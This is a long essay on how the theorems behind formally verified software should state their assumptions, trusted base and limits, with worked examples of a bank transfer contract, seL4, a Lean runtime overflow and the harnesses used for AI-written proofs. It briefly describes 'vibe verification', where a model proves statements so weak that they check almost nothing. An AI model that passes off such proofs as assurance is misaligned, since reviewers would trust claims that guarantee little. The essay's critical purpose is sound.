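OpenNET lists threads, dynamic linking and abnormal hardware behaviour as risks that the proofs leave out. Dynamic linking means loading a library when the program starts instead of building it into the program. These exclusions affect a lot of ordinary use. Most desktop computers and servers have x86 or Arm processors, and their copies of these libraries usually come without sanitizers. A library may also contain different code for different processors. For someone running such a copy, the proof is strong evidence that the shared source code is sound, but it isn't a theorem about the program on their machine.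 Where Claude patched a library, the theorem is about the patched version.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published machine-checked proof to cover a Linux process running a statically linked 64-bit x86 program from start to finish. The x86 instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V, but far more computers use it. Like Anthropic and Theorem Labs, the two companies work on compiled code, so they don't have to trust the compiler and can use the same method for programs written in many languages.

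The Anthropic team also tried proving more than the absence of crashes. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved with Verus that it follows the semantics of CPython, the standard implementation. The team then ran more than 1.7 million generated programs on both. According to OpenNET, 99.95 percent gave the same result, which leaves roughly 850 that didn't, all of them known edge cases. If the proof is right, the interpreter matches the written semantics, so the differences presumably come from places where the written semantics differs from CPython. An envelope for that proof should list those places.

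### One read is safe and two are not

The "permitted uses" entry in the table is the easiest to overlook. Lim and colleagues, who have worked on fuzzing for a decade, argue that it makes fuzz harnesses poor specifications. Their example is a small library that opens a stream of data, reads from it in pieces and closes it. The reading function works roughly like this:

```
read(stream, out, length):
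    if stream.pos >= stream.size: return 0
    if length > stream.size: length = stream.size
    copy length bytes to out, starting at stream.pos
    stream.pos = stream.pos + length
```

The third line should prevent the function from reading past the end of the stream. It compares the requested length with the size of the whole stream, when it should compare it with the number of bytes left. Suppose the stream holds 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 bytes twice:

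| Call | Position | Bytes requested | Bytes left | Bytes copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 40 | 64 | 0 to 39 |
| Second | 40 | 40 | 24 | 40 to 79 |

The stream ends at byte 63, so the second call copies 16 bytes from the memory after it. The caller has done nothing wrong, because reading a stream in pieces is the normal way to use such a library.

The fuzz harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it. At the first read the position is 0, so the stream's size equals the number of bytes left, and the faulty comparison gives the right answer. The procedure used by Anthropic and Theorem Labs therefore proves the harness safe for every input under 64 MB. Raising the limit to 64 GB wouldn't expose the fault, since no input can make this harness read a second time.

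Lim and colleagues constructed this example, so it shows that the gap exists but not how often it hides a bug in a real library. They do report finding new bugs when they tested real libraries with harnesses that allow other sequences of calls, but they don't say how many bugs they found.

### A harness for every legal order of calls

Lim and colleagues propose replacing the fuzz harness with what they call a verification harness. It treats its input as a list of instructions, in which one byte selects an operation (open, read or close) and the next gives its argument. A proof that covers every input then covers every sequence of operations that an input can encode, including open, read 40, read 40. The existing procedure would accept such a harness unchanged. For the faulty library, the proof attempt would fail and expose the bug.

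The harness can't simply perform operations in any order. If it read from a stream after closing it, the program might crash through the caller's fault, and the theorem would be false even for a perfect library. So the harness keeps track of whether a stream is open and skips any operation that would break the rules. In the example the rules are:

- Read only while a stream is open.
- Have at most one stream open at a time, and close only a stream that is open.
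- Use a stream only if opening it succeeded, and never after closing it.
- Never request more bytes than the caller's own buffer can hold.

AI agents extract these rules from the library's code and documentation. One agent writes the harness, and another writes the ordering rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The "eventually" in the TLA+ example is part of this notation. A last step checks that the harness and the ordering rules agree.

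Lim and colleagues did this for 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs Anthropic and Theorem Labs had released. On average, the fuzz harnesses call 22.1 percent of the functions a library offers, and the new harnesses call 89.3 percent. For cJSON, the figure rose from 6.5 to 100 percent, and for zlib from 58.0 to 93.2 percent.

These percentages probably understate the strength of the original proofs, because they count only the functions named in the harness, and a single call to a parser may run most of the library's code. A high percentage can also overstate how much a harness tests. For example, the fuzz harness for the cgif library already names every function but may call them in only one order.

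The paper's example harness also leaves out some legal callers, although it is described as covering them all. It computes the number of bytes to read as a remainder after division by 64, which gives 0 to 63, so it never requests 64. That request is legal, because the caller's buffer holds 64 bytes, and the original fuzz harness makes it. The new harness also takes the length of a stream from a single byte, so no stream is longer than 255 bytes. And it never has two streams open at once, although Lim and colleagues mention programs that do as legitimate users of the library. These limits are easy to fix in a short example, but they show that a harness written to widen the permitted uses also needs a statement of which uses it covers.

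The bigger difficulty is proof. A fuzz harness makes the same few calls from a fresh start, so a prover can follow them one by one. A verification harness can make millions of calls, each starting from the state the last one left, so the prover needs an invariant that every call preserves. In this example, the invariant is that the position never exceeds the size of the stream. A correct reading function preserves it, but the faulty one leaves the position at 80 in a stream of 64 bytes. For a real library, the invariant has to describe linked structures in memory and which part of the program owns each buffer, and the prover has to show that the compiled machine code preserves it.

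Lim and colleagues haven't proved their harnesses and have released them as challenges for others. They left out two encryption libraries, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, because each offers more than 2,000 functions and nobody could properly review a harness that large. This is a serious gap because much other software depends on those two libraries. For smaller libraries, teams can use the harnesses for ordinary fuzzing while they wait for proofs.

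### What a mature project still trusts

The seL4 microkernel has had machine-checked proofs since 2009, and its developers publish what those proofs take for granted. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes these items:

- About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors are correct. They handle entry to and exit from the kernel and direct access to the hardware, including its caches.
- The 1,200 or so lines that start the kernel leave it in the right initial state.
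- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- No device other than the processor and its memory unit writes to memory in a harmful way. Many devices can write to memory directly, and a faulty one could overwrite the kernel.
- The developers have identified every condition needed for the kernel's own use of virtual memory to be safe. They proved the conditions they listed, but the proof assistant can't tell whether the list is complete, and the page says frankly that readers have to trust them on this.
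- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the model includes every channel through which they could. The developers know that it doesn't, because it leaves out timing.

The page argues that assumptions "are not limitations or problems", because they reduce what someone has to examine from many thousands of lines to a few small pieces. That is fair for the assembly code, which an expert can read in a day or two. It is less reassuring for devices, because anyone who adds a driver for a device with direct memory access has to verify the driver too, and that may be a project in itself.

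A trusted base can shrink over time. According to seL4's account of its proofs, in 2009 the project had proved only that the kernel's C code matched its specification, so the compiler had to be trusted. On some processors, an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output, provided the developers build the kernel with the right settings. The compiler then no longer has to be trusted, but some of the verification tools do, including Z3 and SONOLAR, which offer less assurance than a proof assistant.

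A proof also holds only for a specific configuration of the system. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns that downloading seL4 doesn't give a user a verified kernel, because the available proofs depend on how the user configures it. Even with a verified configuration, a system's parts stay isolated from one another only if the system is designed and initialized correctly.

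### A memory fault underneath a proof

The attack on the verified zlib library described earlier also exposed a fault in the trusted base. It was a memory fault in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on for tasks such as reserving memory. The person who set up the attack had first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early.

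To store n bytes, the Lean 4 runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, using the extra 24 for its own records. It computes this sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. An attacker can write a tiny archive whose stated size is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The sum should then be 2⁶⁴ + 23, but the runtime gets 23. It therefore reserves too little memory and reads in data as if there were room for all 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, overwriting the memory next to it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that the fault was in every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026 and that a five-line program could trigger it. A fix was awaiting approval at the time.

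The round-trip theorem still holds for the Lean code, because the oversized request came from the unproved archive reader. The size check missing from that reader would have stopped this attack too. A check at the edge of the verified code is therefore worth having even when the code behind it is fully proved, because it keeps strange values away from unproved components.

The Ethereum Foundation points out that Lean's trusted base also includes its elaborator, which translates what people write into the simpler language that the kernel checks. A fault in the elaborator can't make the kernel accept a false theorem, but it could make the kernel accept a valid proof of a different theorem from the one the user wrote.

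In 2011, random testing of the partly verified C compiler CompCert found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimization passes. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave clients wrong answers. All 16 came from false assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code. Fonseca and colleagues then built a testing tool aimed at those places, and it could detect 13 of the bugs automatically.

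This evidence covers only three systems and dates from 2017, which is old for this field. But the Lean fault fits the pattern closely, since it was in the runtime and an unverified archive reader triggered it. A team with limited time for testing should spend much of it on the assumptions its proofs depend on.

### Keeping track of who checks each assumption

Kanig, Chapman and colleagues, in *Explicit Assumptions*, describe how one large project did this by hand. They call it Project X because they can't reveal its name. Its user-interface program had about 61,000 lines of SPARK and 26,000 lines of C. The SPARK tools could analyse only the first part, but the SPARK code called the C code, and every such call rested on assumptions about what the C function would do. The team listed the assumptions and assigned each one a check. Four of the ten were:

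| What the SPARK proof assumes about a C function | How the team checked it |
|---|---|
| Its parameters have matching types | A tool generated both sets of types from one description |
| It has no side effects | An automatic analyser enforced coding rules for C |
| It meets its postcondition | Code review and tests |
| It has no run-time errors | Tests |

For example, the SPARK code read an error value after each call, so the proof assumed that the C function always set one. SPARK's analysis would have confirmed this for a SPARK function. For C, the reviewer's checklist required the function to set the value in every case, and the programmers did this in the function's first line.

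Kanig and colleagues consider the approach reliable but complain about the time, expense and paperwork, especially as the project went through several redesigns of its interface. It also took an expert to draw up the list. They therefore propose that a verification tool should print the assumptions along with each result, in this form:

A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ → C

The result of a proof can be stated as a claim C that holds if all the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold. Kanig and colleagues prefer "claim" to "guarantee", because nothing is guaranteed until somebody has verified the assumptions. Tests and reviews can report their results in the same form, so a test of code written in C may establish an assumption that a SPARK proof needs. A program can then work out which claims have complete support, what remains to be checked, and which claims lose support if an assumption turns out to be false.

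For the bank, suppose a verifier has proved the contract for `transfer`. Two further assumptions matter. One is that the database carries out each transfer as a single step, and the other is that no other program changes the balances:

```
single_step and only_writer  ->  the total of all balances never changes
single_step and only_writer  ->  no account is ever overdrawn
(no further assumption)      ->  transfer never accepts a negative amount
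```

A year later, another team at the bank writes a program that pays interest by adding it directly to the balances, which makes `only_writer` false. A query would show that the first two claims are no longer supported and that the third is unaffected. The second claim may well still be true, because paying interest doesn't overdraw an account, but it needs a new argument. Without the list, the interest team would have no reason to know that a proof depended on their not writing to that table.

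### An envelope for the transfer

The contract with three cases is now precise enough for a complete envelope. The bank keeps balances in cents:

| Field | Entry for `transfer` |
|---|---|
| Exact theorem | If the amount is zero, negative or more than the payer has, `transfer` refuses and changes no balance. Otherwise it accepts. If the two accounts are the same, no balance changes. If they differ, the payer's balance falls by exactly the amount, the recipient's rises by exactly the amount, and no other balance changes. |
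| Admitted inputs | Any 64-bit whole number as the amount; any two existing accounts; no negative balance at the start, and a total of at most 2⁶³ − 1 cents across all accounts |
| Permitted uses | Any number of calls in any order, one at a time |
| Environment model | A table of balances in memory, with no crashes, power failures or network |
| Assumptions | The database makes overlapping calls behave as if they came one at a time (check: tests that send overlapping payments). No other program changes the balances (check: the database's access permissions). A crash leaves a transfer either complete or not started (check: tests that interrupt the database). |
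| Trusted base | The contract itself, the verifier, the compiler and its runtime, the database, the operating system and the hardware |

The proof needs the limit on the total because a signed 64-bit number can't exceed 2⁶³ − 1. Without the limit, a deposit into a very large account could overflow, much as the sum in Lean's runtime did. If no balance is negative and the balances total at most 2⁶³ − 1 cents, no single balance can be larger than that. A transfer never changes the total, so this remains true after every call. The limit is about 92 quadrillion dollars, so it won't restrict the bank in practice.

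The permitted uses can be broad because the contract covers a call from any admitted balances and guarantees that the balances are still admitted afterwards. Any number of calls can therefore follow one another. The proof about the stream library lacked this property because its single read always began at position 0.

Writing the table also shows which assumptions have weak support. The bank has only tests for its assumptions about overlapping calls and crashes, both of which concern the database. If it runs the database on several servers, it might write a state model of how they share transfers. This would let it check an assumption it had only tested, for the cases the model covers.

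The envelope also shows that the theorem doesn't protect a customer from paying twice when the app resends a request. "Any number of calls" includes two copies of the same request, and `transfer` carries out both, as the contract requires. To rule out the double payment, the bank needs a separate theorem, with its own envelope, about the component that receives requests. One of its assumptions would be that the app gives every payment a new number and reuses that number when it resends the request.

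## Writing the limitation statement

A specialist who reads the envelope for `transfer` can work out that it allows double payments. The bank's customer support staff will probably read "any number of calls in any order" as good news, and the phrase won't help them answer a customer who has just paid the rent twice.

The envelope sets the limits of what the team claims to have proved, in terms a specialist can check. Support staff and others who rely on the system need a limitation statement, in which the team explains what it hasn't shown, what could go wrong as a result, and what else guards against those failures.

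One document can't easily do both jobs. For example, in *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the messaging app Signal's code, such as the secrecy of the handshake that starts a conversation. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics that people have to trust. A cryptographer may want to read those 26,000 lines, but a journalist deciding whether to contact a source through Signal needs to know that the proofs don't protect against someone who picks up an unlocked phone.

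Even specialists can take a long time to understand a theorem. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand the main seL4 theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

### From the envelope to the statement

A team that has an envelope can work from it:

1. Go through the fields and write down what lies outside each one.
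2. For each item, describe what would happen, how likely it is and how serious.
3. Name the other safeguard, or write that there is none.
4. Name an owner, and an event or date after which the entry expires.

For `transfer`, the first step gives this:

| Field | Question to ask | Answer for `transfer` |
|---|---|---|
| Exact theorem | What harm can happen while the theorem holds? | A thief makes a payment, or the app sends one request twice |
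| Admitted inputs | What happens beyond the limits? | A balance could overflow |
| Permitted uses | How else might people use it? | Two payments run at the same moment |
| Environment model | What does the model simplify? | Two account numbers might share one balance |
| Assumptions | What if this one is false? | Another program changes the balances, or a crash interrupts a payment |
| Trusted base | What if this part has a fault? | The verifier accepts a false proof |

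A team that looks only for broken conditions will miss the case in the first row. When a thief makes a payment, every condition in the envelope may hold, and `transfer` then does exactly what the theorem requires.

Likelihood is the hardest entry to fill in. If nobody has searched for a failure, "unknown" is a better entry than "unlikely". In November 2012, Murray and others completed a proof that seL4 keeps programs from leaking information to one another. When they wrote up the result, they warned that it might not cover processor registers that the kernel never reads, and gave the example of a careless port of seL4 to a new platform. Murray and van Oorschot recount that Anna Lyons found a leak of this kind within a month, on the platform the team had verified. The researchers had predicted this kind of failure but had imagined it on a different platform.

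An entry of "unlikely" should come with a reason. In August 2026 Lean's developers published two postmortems about their proof-checking kernel after AI agents turned out to be very good at finding its faults. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now includes four additional kernels and a command that rechecks a proof with all of them. One of the four has its own proof of consistency. De Moura still warns that the compiler or runtime underneath it could have a bug, and recommends also using a kernel written in Rust, because the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both. A team that rechecks its proof this way could write this entry for its trusted base: "A fault in the proof checker could have let a false theorem through. This is unlikely, because we rechecked the proof with five kernels, which don't all use the same compiler."

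The owner of an entry should be someone who can act on the problem. Murray and van Oorschot separate conditions that the operator controls from expectations about attackers and facts about the world. For example, seL4's information-flow proof holds only if the operator turns off device interrupts, the signals devices send to interrupt the processor, so the person who configures the system can own that entry. However, no operator can make memory chips behave perfectly. In a row-hammer attack, a program changes data it has no access to by repeatedly reading nearby memory. The owner of an entry like this can follow news of such attacks and prepare a response.

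### A statement for the transfer

The bank's statement might look like this. The frequencies are invented, and a real bank would take them from its incident records.

> **Limits of the proof for `transfer`, December 2026.** We have proved that `transfer` either moves exactly the requested amount or refuses and changes nothing. We have not shown that the customer wanted the payment. The problems below can still occur. This statement expires on 1 June 2027, or earlier if we change `transfer`.

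| What could still happen | How likely and how serious | Other safeguards | Owner, and when to review early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud: a thief logs in as a customer, or tricks a customer into paying | Every week; a customer can lose thousands | Customers must confirm payments above 1,000, and unconfirmed payments can't exceed 2,000 a day. We have no safeguard in the software against a customer who confirms a payment to a fraudster. | Fraud team; when losses rise or a limit changes |
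| Repeated requests: the app loses its connection, resends a request, and the customer pays twice | A few times a month; we can usually recover the money | None yet. Support staff must check for a second payment by hand. | App team; when the app starts numbering requests |
| Concurrent requests: two payments leave an account at the same moment and overdraw it | Rare; we could lose the overdrawn amount | Tests that send overlapping payments, and a nightly search for negative balances | Database team; when we upgrade the database or add a server |
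| Interrupted or outside changes: a crash stops a payment halfway, or another program alters a balance | Rare; money could go missing from an account | Tests that interrupt the database, access permissions, and a nightly comparison of balances with payment records | Database team; when another program gets write access |
| Same-account transfers: the proof covers a payment from an account to itself, but not two account numbers that share one balance | Unknown; somebody could create money repeatedly | The database refuses to attach a second number to a balance | Accounts team; when we import another bank's accounts |
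| Number overflow: balances total more than 92 quadrillion dollars, and a large one turns negative | Practically impossible in dollars | The deposit program refuses deposits that would pass the limit | Database team; when we add a currency |
| Faulty tools: the verifier, compiler or hardware has a fault that makes the proof worthless | Unlikely, because many other teams use the same tools; could affect every account | The tests and nightly checks above | Proof team; when a supplier reports a fault |

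The limitation statement lists fraud first because it does the most harm, although the proof does not cover it. Overflow goes near the bottom, even though specifying it in the envelope took care.

The condition for reviewing the overflow entry is important. Suppose the bank later holds the cryptocurrency ether and stores it in the smallest unit, 10¹⁸ of which make one ether. A signed 64-bit number would then overflow at about 9.2 ether, so an overflow that was practically impossible before could happen on the first day.

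The most useful entry for support staff is probably "None yet", because they learn from it that the bank has to deal with the double payment and that they have to look for it themselves.

### An honest admission and a missing case

*Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, by Eitan Farchi of IBM Research, is a useful real example because it is also about moving money. Farchi wrote a specification for transfers in plain language with some mathematics, and ChatGPT wrote Python programs that simulate a small bank. The main property is that the total of all balances never changes. ChatGPT drafted proofs of this property. Farchi reviewed the proofs without a proof checker, and nobody read the generated code line by line.

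Farchi states the paper's limitations with unusual candor. The abstract, where most readers will see it, discloses the largest gap, which is that the proofs cover the specification and don't establish that the generated code follows it. The discussion of limits adds that the program compares the total before and after each transfer as a safeguard, but this catches an error only if the simulation runs into it. Farchi also says that the same person wrote the specification and judged whether the results were correct, and that the exact version of ChatGPT is unknown.

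The specification doesn't require the two accounts to be different, and a bank that wanted to use it would still miss this problem. For a transfer from an account to itself, the formal version therefore contains the same contradiction as version 3 of the contract. The proof adds the two accounts' changes as if the accounts were always different. A programmer or a model has to decide how to handle a self-transfer, and one possible choice creates money.

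The comparison of totals would catch that, but only if somebody tried a self-transfer. To judge whether the simulation had tried enough, Farchi used a list of five conditions that ChatGPT proposed, and concluded that together they cover every path that could break the rule. The list requires transfers between distinct accounts and never asks for one within an account. A run could therefore meet all five conditions, and report 100 percent coverage as Farchi's did, without trying the case most likely to break the rule. (The simulation picks accounts at random, so it may have tried some by luck.)

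Farchi's review did catch another omission. An early version of the formal interface let a user move money out of somebody else's account. The proof couldn't expose this, because theft doesn't change the total. For a real bank, this would belong at the top of the limitation statement.

The statement could also have named a stronger safeguard for the gap between specification and code. In *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, Crichton (2026) calls this gap a common issue with verification tools and mentions differential testing as a workaround. For transfers, that would mean comparing the generated code with a reference model a few lines long.

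### A receipt instead of the code

GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026) presents a prototype, built with Microsoft Research, that moves this information into everyday code review. A team first agrees in plain language on what it wants, for example that only admin accounts get admin tokens (credentials for acting as an administrator). Two reviewers must approve this record of intent. An agent then turns what it can into a Verus specification, proves that the code meets it, and checks the rest with tests. When the team merges the code, the reviewers read a short receipt instead of every line.

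Each result has a label showing whether it rests on a proof or on tests. This is better than a single green tick because a reviewer can see, for instance, that the evidence for an outside cryptography library comes only from tests. GitHub Next also warns about "vibe verification", in which a model proves statements so weak that they rule out almost nothing. The approval of intent and a separate search for gaps by a language model are meant to prevent this.

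The labels leave out the consequences. A reviewer who sees "Tests only" beside a cryptography library can't tell what an attacker could do if the library fails, or whether anything else would stop the attacker. A requirement that nobody thought of also has no result to label. A team could add a short note to each weak entry: "Tests only. If the signature check fails, anyone can become an administrator. Tokens expire after an hour. The security team owns this."

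It is an open question whether reviewers would read receipts more carefully than code. In the caption to its diagram of how reviewers' time would change, GitHub Next states that the widths are illustrative and not measured, which is a good limitation statement.

### The word "verified"

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification but wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software". Keles wants them to name the properties they verified instead, and to always list what they proved, what they didn't prove and what they trust.

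A bug found by testing is easy to confirm because the report can include an input that triggers it, which anyone can try. A proof is harder to confirm because it covers every input, and a mistake in a definition or in the model of the machine can invalidate the whole claim. A computer checks the proof itself, but people have to check the definitions and models, which is difficult.

When only a few research groups could produce such proofs, their reputations gave people reason to believe that "verified" meant something substantial. Other researchers closely reviewed CompCert and seL4 and built on them, but Keles notes that both still had bugs. AI has now increased the amount of "formally verified software", perhaps a thousandfold by Keles's guess, and reviewers can't give all of it the same scrutiny.

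Murray and van Oorschot had similar doubts about the word eight years earlier. They point out that nobody calls a bridge "proved" safe, although engineers use mathematics to design it. When specialists call a system "proved secure", they mean that it can withstand every attack that fits their model, but many people without training assume that it can withstand every possible attack.

But their argument also casts doubt on Keles's remedy. They compare lists of assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy, which people discover after a disaster. Most users can't judge whether an assumption about a processor is true, so a complete list may protect its writers more than the users.

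The label is of some use to specialists, who know to look at the assumptions when they see it. In *A Correctness Approach for Modern Systems Software*, Brooker (2026) keeps the word "correct" but defines it as matching the specification, and adds that this is useful only if the specification matches what programmers expect.

Keles's wording seems the better default, mainly because the limit is part of the claim. Anyone who copies "proved never to change the total of all balances" also copies the limit, which is lost if they copy only "verified". The wording still has to name a specific property. "We verified key security properties" follows the advice but gives a customer almost no information.

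### How statements fail

A limitation statement that is true of every project is useless. For example, OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, includes a warning on a project's badge page that "even formal methods can fail if the specifications or assumptions are wrong". The warning is correct, but users can't act on it. If a sentence would fit another project's statement unchanged, it probably needs to include a specific failure.

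Brooker states a specific limit beside each claim about a lease client, a small library that lets programs take turns using a shared resource. A model checker explored 10,198,126 states, but only for two clients, three steps and three writes. A separate proof covers any number of clients, but adds a solver called cvc5 to the trusted base. From these limits, a reader can work out what might still be wrong, such as a fault in cvc5.

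A long list can also leave out the most important failure, as Farchi's does for self-transfers. Sometimes researchers mention it, but under "future work". *TLA-Verus* (2026), a post on the distributed systems blog Metadata, criticizes a workshop paper that begins by complaining that nothing ties TLA+ specifications to code. The researchers then translate such specifications into Verus and have AI agents prove properties of them, but leave the link to the code for later. The post points out that nothing establishes that the translations mean the same as the originals either. "Future work" describes the researchers' plans, but someone who wants to use the result needs to know that the code may not behave as proved, and that comparing recorded runs with the specification is a safeguard available today.

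Good limitation statements also get lost when other people summarize the work. Keles credits Anthropic and Theorem Labs with stating the limits of their no-crash proofs in the announcement. Smith (2026) then wrote in the headline of *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Claude verified 123 libraries, but the article makes the narrower claim that Claude proved security properties of their compiled code. Reports also disagree on the size of the project, which Keles puts at a billion lines of proof, more than five times the figure in Smith's headline.

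Teams can't control headlines, but they can write the one-sentence summary themselves and include the most serious limitation. The bank's summary might read, "We have proved that transfers never create or destroy money, but not that they stop a thief."

### Whether anyone reads them

There seems to be little direct evidence that people act on limitation statements. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found that Google listed over 8,300 pages mentioning seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free". The second result for "seL4 proofs" was a page from the project explaining why the proofs don't guarantee this. This suggests that a clear and easily found statement didn't stop the exaggeration. The evidence is weak because a page denying that seL4 is unhackable would also count, and nobody knows what the readers did next.

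Tolmach and Klaus describe the split in replies to Boris Cherny's announcement that Claude had found bugs by translating code into Lean. Some readers concluded that verification now took only one prompt, and others dismissed it all as pretence. They were replying to a social media post, so their reactions reveal little about how people treat a careful statement.

A team can test its limitation statement in an afternoon by giving it to a few support staff and asking what they would do if a customer reported paying twice. If the staff say the proof rules this out, the statement needs rewriting.

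A design that doesn't depend on anyone reading the limitation statement is safer still. A lease guarantees that only one program at a time does the work if each program acts soon enough after checking that it still holds the lease. Brooker puts that condition in a comment beside the call that checks the lease, where programmers will see it as they copy the example. The library also offers a way to write data without relying on clocks, because the database rejects the write if the program has lost its lease. A slow program that uses this method can't corrupt that data, even if the programmer hasn't read about the limits.

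## Keeping specification and software in step

The bank's limitation statement expires early if somebody changes `transfer`, but it can become false even if nobody does. For example, the bank may decide to charge a fee, or another team's program may start changing balances. Intent, specification and software can each change without the other two, and automatic checks compare only the specification with the software.

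*Who Keeps the Spec Honest?* (Eisele, 2026) describes a shopping-cart policy whose design changed from 30 days to 90. The build could not detect the change because the code and the tests both still used 30, so every test passed, and every requirement was still linked to its test.

A test or proof that checks the real code will usually fail if a software change breaks the specification, but checks on a separate TLA+ model will still pass, because changing the code doesn't change the model.

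Two parts of one specification can also contradict each other. Breunig published a software library as a plain-language description and about 750 tests, from which an AI agent writes the code (*Learnings from a No-Code Library*, 2026). Users soon reported a test that violated a rounding rule in the description.

### What to recheck after each kind of change

| Change | Example | What to rerun | Which claims lapse |
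|---|---|---|---|
| New requirement | Customers pay a fee of 1 to the bank on each transfer | The faithfulness checks on the new specification, then every check of the software against it | For good: "the payer's balance falls by exactly the amount" and "no other balance changes". The rest lapse until the new proof succeeds. |
| Change to the specified code | `transfer` stores balances in a faster way | All tests and the proof; for a separate model, the comparison with recorded runs | All claims about the new version, until the checks pass |
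| Change to other code | A new program pays interest into accounts | The check for every assumption that the new code could break | Those that depend on a broken assumption |
| New compiler, verifier, database or processor | The bank moves to Arm servers | All tests on the new platform, and the checks on assumptions about it; also the proof, if the verifier is new or the theorem is about compiled code | Claims about the running program. A theorem about the source code still holds, but its trusted base has changed. |
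| New model inside the system | The assistant that pays rent gets a newer language model | Measurements of its error rate, and attacks on it | The measured error rates. Payment limits enforced by ordinary code still hold. |
| New model as the coding agent | A different AI now maintains `transfer` | A trial on rules for which the bank has trusted test cases | None, until the new agent changes something |

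A claim about an old version remains true of that version. Each published claim should therefore name the version it covers, so that nobody applies it to a later one by mistake.

### A working routine

The specification belongs in the same repository as the code, so that one change can update both and a reviewer sees them side by side. The team should also store the proofs there, as AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team* recommends for GNATprove, the verifier for SPARK. Anyone with the stored results can replay the proofs without searching for them again. AdaCore suggests that a nightly job update the stored files, because conflicts will keep occurring if every developer updates them.

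Tests, short property-based runs and the search for functions without postconditions are fast enough to run on every change. Full proofs and large model-checking runs can be done overnight. The code may then be in the repository for a day without a valid proof, so the team should release only a version whose slow checks have finished.

A named person should approve anything that weakens the specification or lets the software skip a check. In SPARK, a programmer who marks a warning as a false alarm must give a reason, and AdaCore's example reads "reviewed by John Smith". A wrong approval can hide other faults too, because SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, assumes that each check succeeded when it analyses the code after it. If a programmer wrongly dismisses a warning about division by zero, GNATprove also ignores anything that would go wrong later in runs where the divisor is zero.

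The team also needs a log of changes to its assumptions. An entry for the interest program might be:

```
4 December 2026   only_writer is now false
Reason:           the interest program adds money to balances
Withdrawn:        "the total of all balances never changes"
Needs new proof:  "no account is ever overdrawn"
Approved by:      M. Ruiz, database team
```

GNATprove can list some of the assumptions that remain after a run, and comparing each night's list with the previous night's will reveal new ones. The team still has to supply the assumptions about people and hardware.

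AI agents make many small decisions that nobody writes down. Breunig's prototype, Plumb, reads each code change and the conversation with the coding agent, lists the decisions it finds, and blocks the change until a person has approved, edited or rejected them. It then updates the specification. Breunig made Plumb a compulsory step because agents tend to ignore optional instructions. But reviewing five decisions after a quick fix is irritating, the tool sometimes lists the same decision twice, and Breunig hasn't tested it on a large project.

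### Telling a stronger specification from a weaker one

Code that satisfied the old specification will also satisfy a weaker one, so a weakening rarely makes a check fail. Somebody has to notice it in the edit itself. Suppose an agent proposes two additions to the three-case contract for `transfer`, which so far covers every request between existing accounts:

```
+ requires src != dst
+ ensures  len(log) == old(len(log)) + 1
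```

Both lines add a condition, but only the second makes the contract stricter, because every call must now also leave one new entry in a log. The first weakens the contract by excluding payments from an account to itself, the case that cost iToken $8 million.

If P and Q are the old precondition and postcondition, and P′ and Q′ are the new ones, the new contract is at least as strong when both of these hold:

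- P → P′. The new contract covers every call that the old one covered.
- (P ∧ Q′) → Q. For those calls, the old contract allowed every result that the new one allows.

The `src != dst` edit fails the first test because a transfer from A to A is a counterexample. The log edit passes both tests. Removing a precondition strengthens a contract and removing a postcondition weakens it, so you can't tell from the number of added or deleted lines whether an edit made the contract stronger or weaker. A verifier can often check the two implications and may provide a counterexample if one fails.

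Some edits make a contract neither stronger nor weaker. For example, if the bank decides to accept transfers of zero, which it used to refuse, the old and new contracts require different answers to the same request. The team should treat such an edit as a new requirement.

The reviewer must also check edits to the definitions and assumptions that the contract uses. An old assumption can become a problem even if nobody edits it. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes a verified garbage collector, a program that frees memory no longer in use. Its original proof didn't cover objects that a program can modify after creating them. Modifying an old object can make it point to a newer one, and the specification still contained a premise that ruled out such pointers. Supporting modifiable objects required removing that premise, which made the theorem stronger.

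### A restaurant's payment system

Dubray (2026) tested whether recorded runs can keep specifications accurate for software in daily use (*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*). MongoDB had already compared TLA+ models with recordings from its database drivers (*Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, 2026). Dubray applied the idea to the card-payment software of his own Thai restaurant in Washington State. Most of that software is difficult because the register and the card terminal have no direct connection. The register polls the payment company, Finix, every two seconds to get the result from the terminal.

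Dubray recorded 101 steps from 23 scenarios, such as a declined card or a customer who taps just as a waiter cancels. Seven language models then received about 3,000 lines of source code and wrote specifications in three forms, five times each. One form was a plain JavaScript function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Another used SAM, a programming pattern of Dubray's own with a supporting library, and the third was TLA+. A program graded each specification by the share of recorded steps it reproduced exactly. The results for four of the models were:

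| Model | Plain function | SAM | TLA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.8% | 0% | 79.6% |
| Mistral Large | 97.0% | 79.6% | 34.5% |

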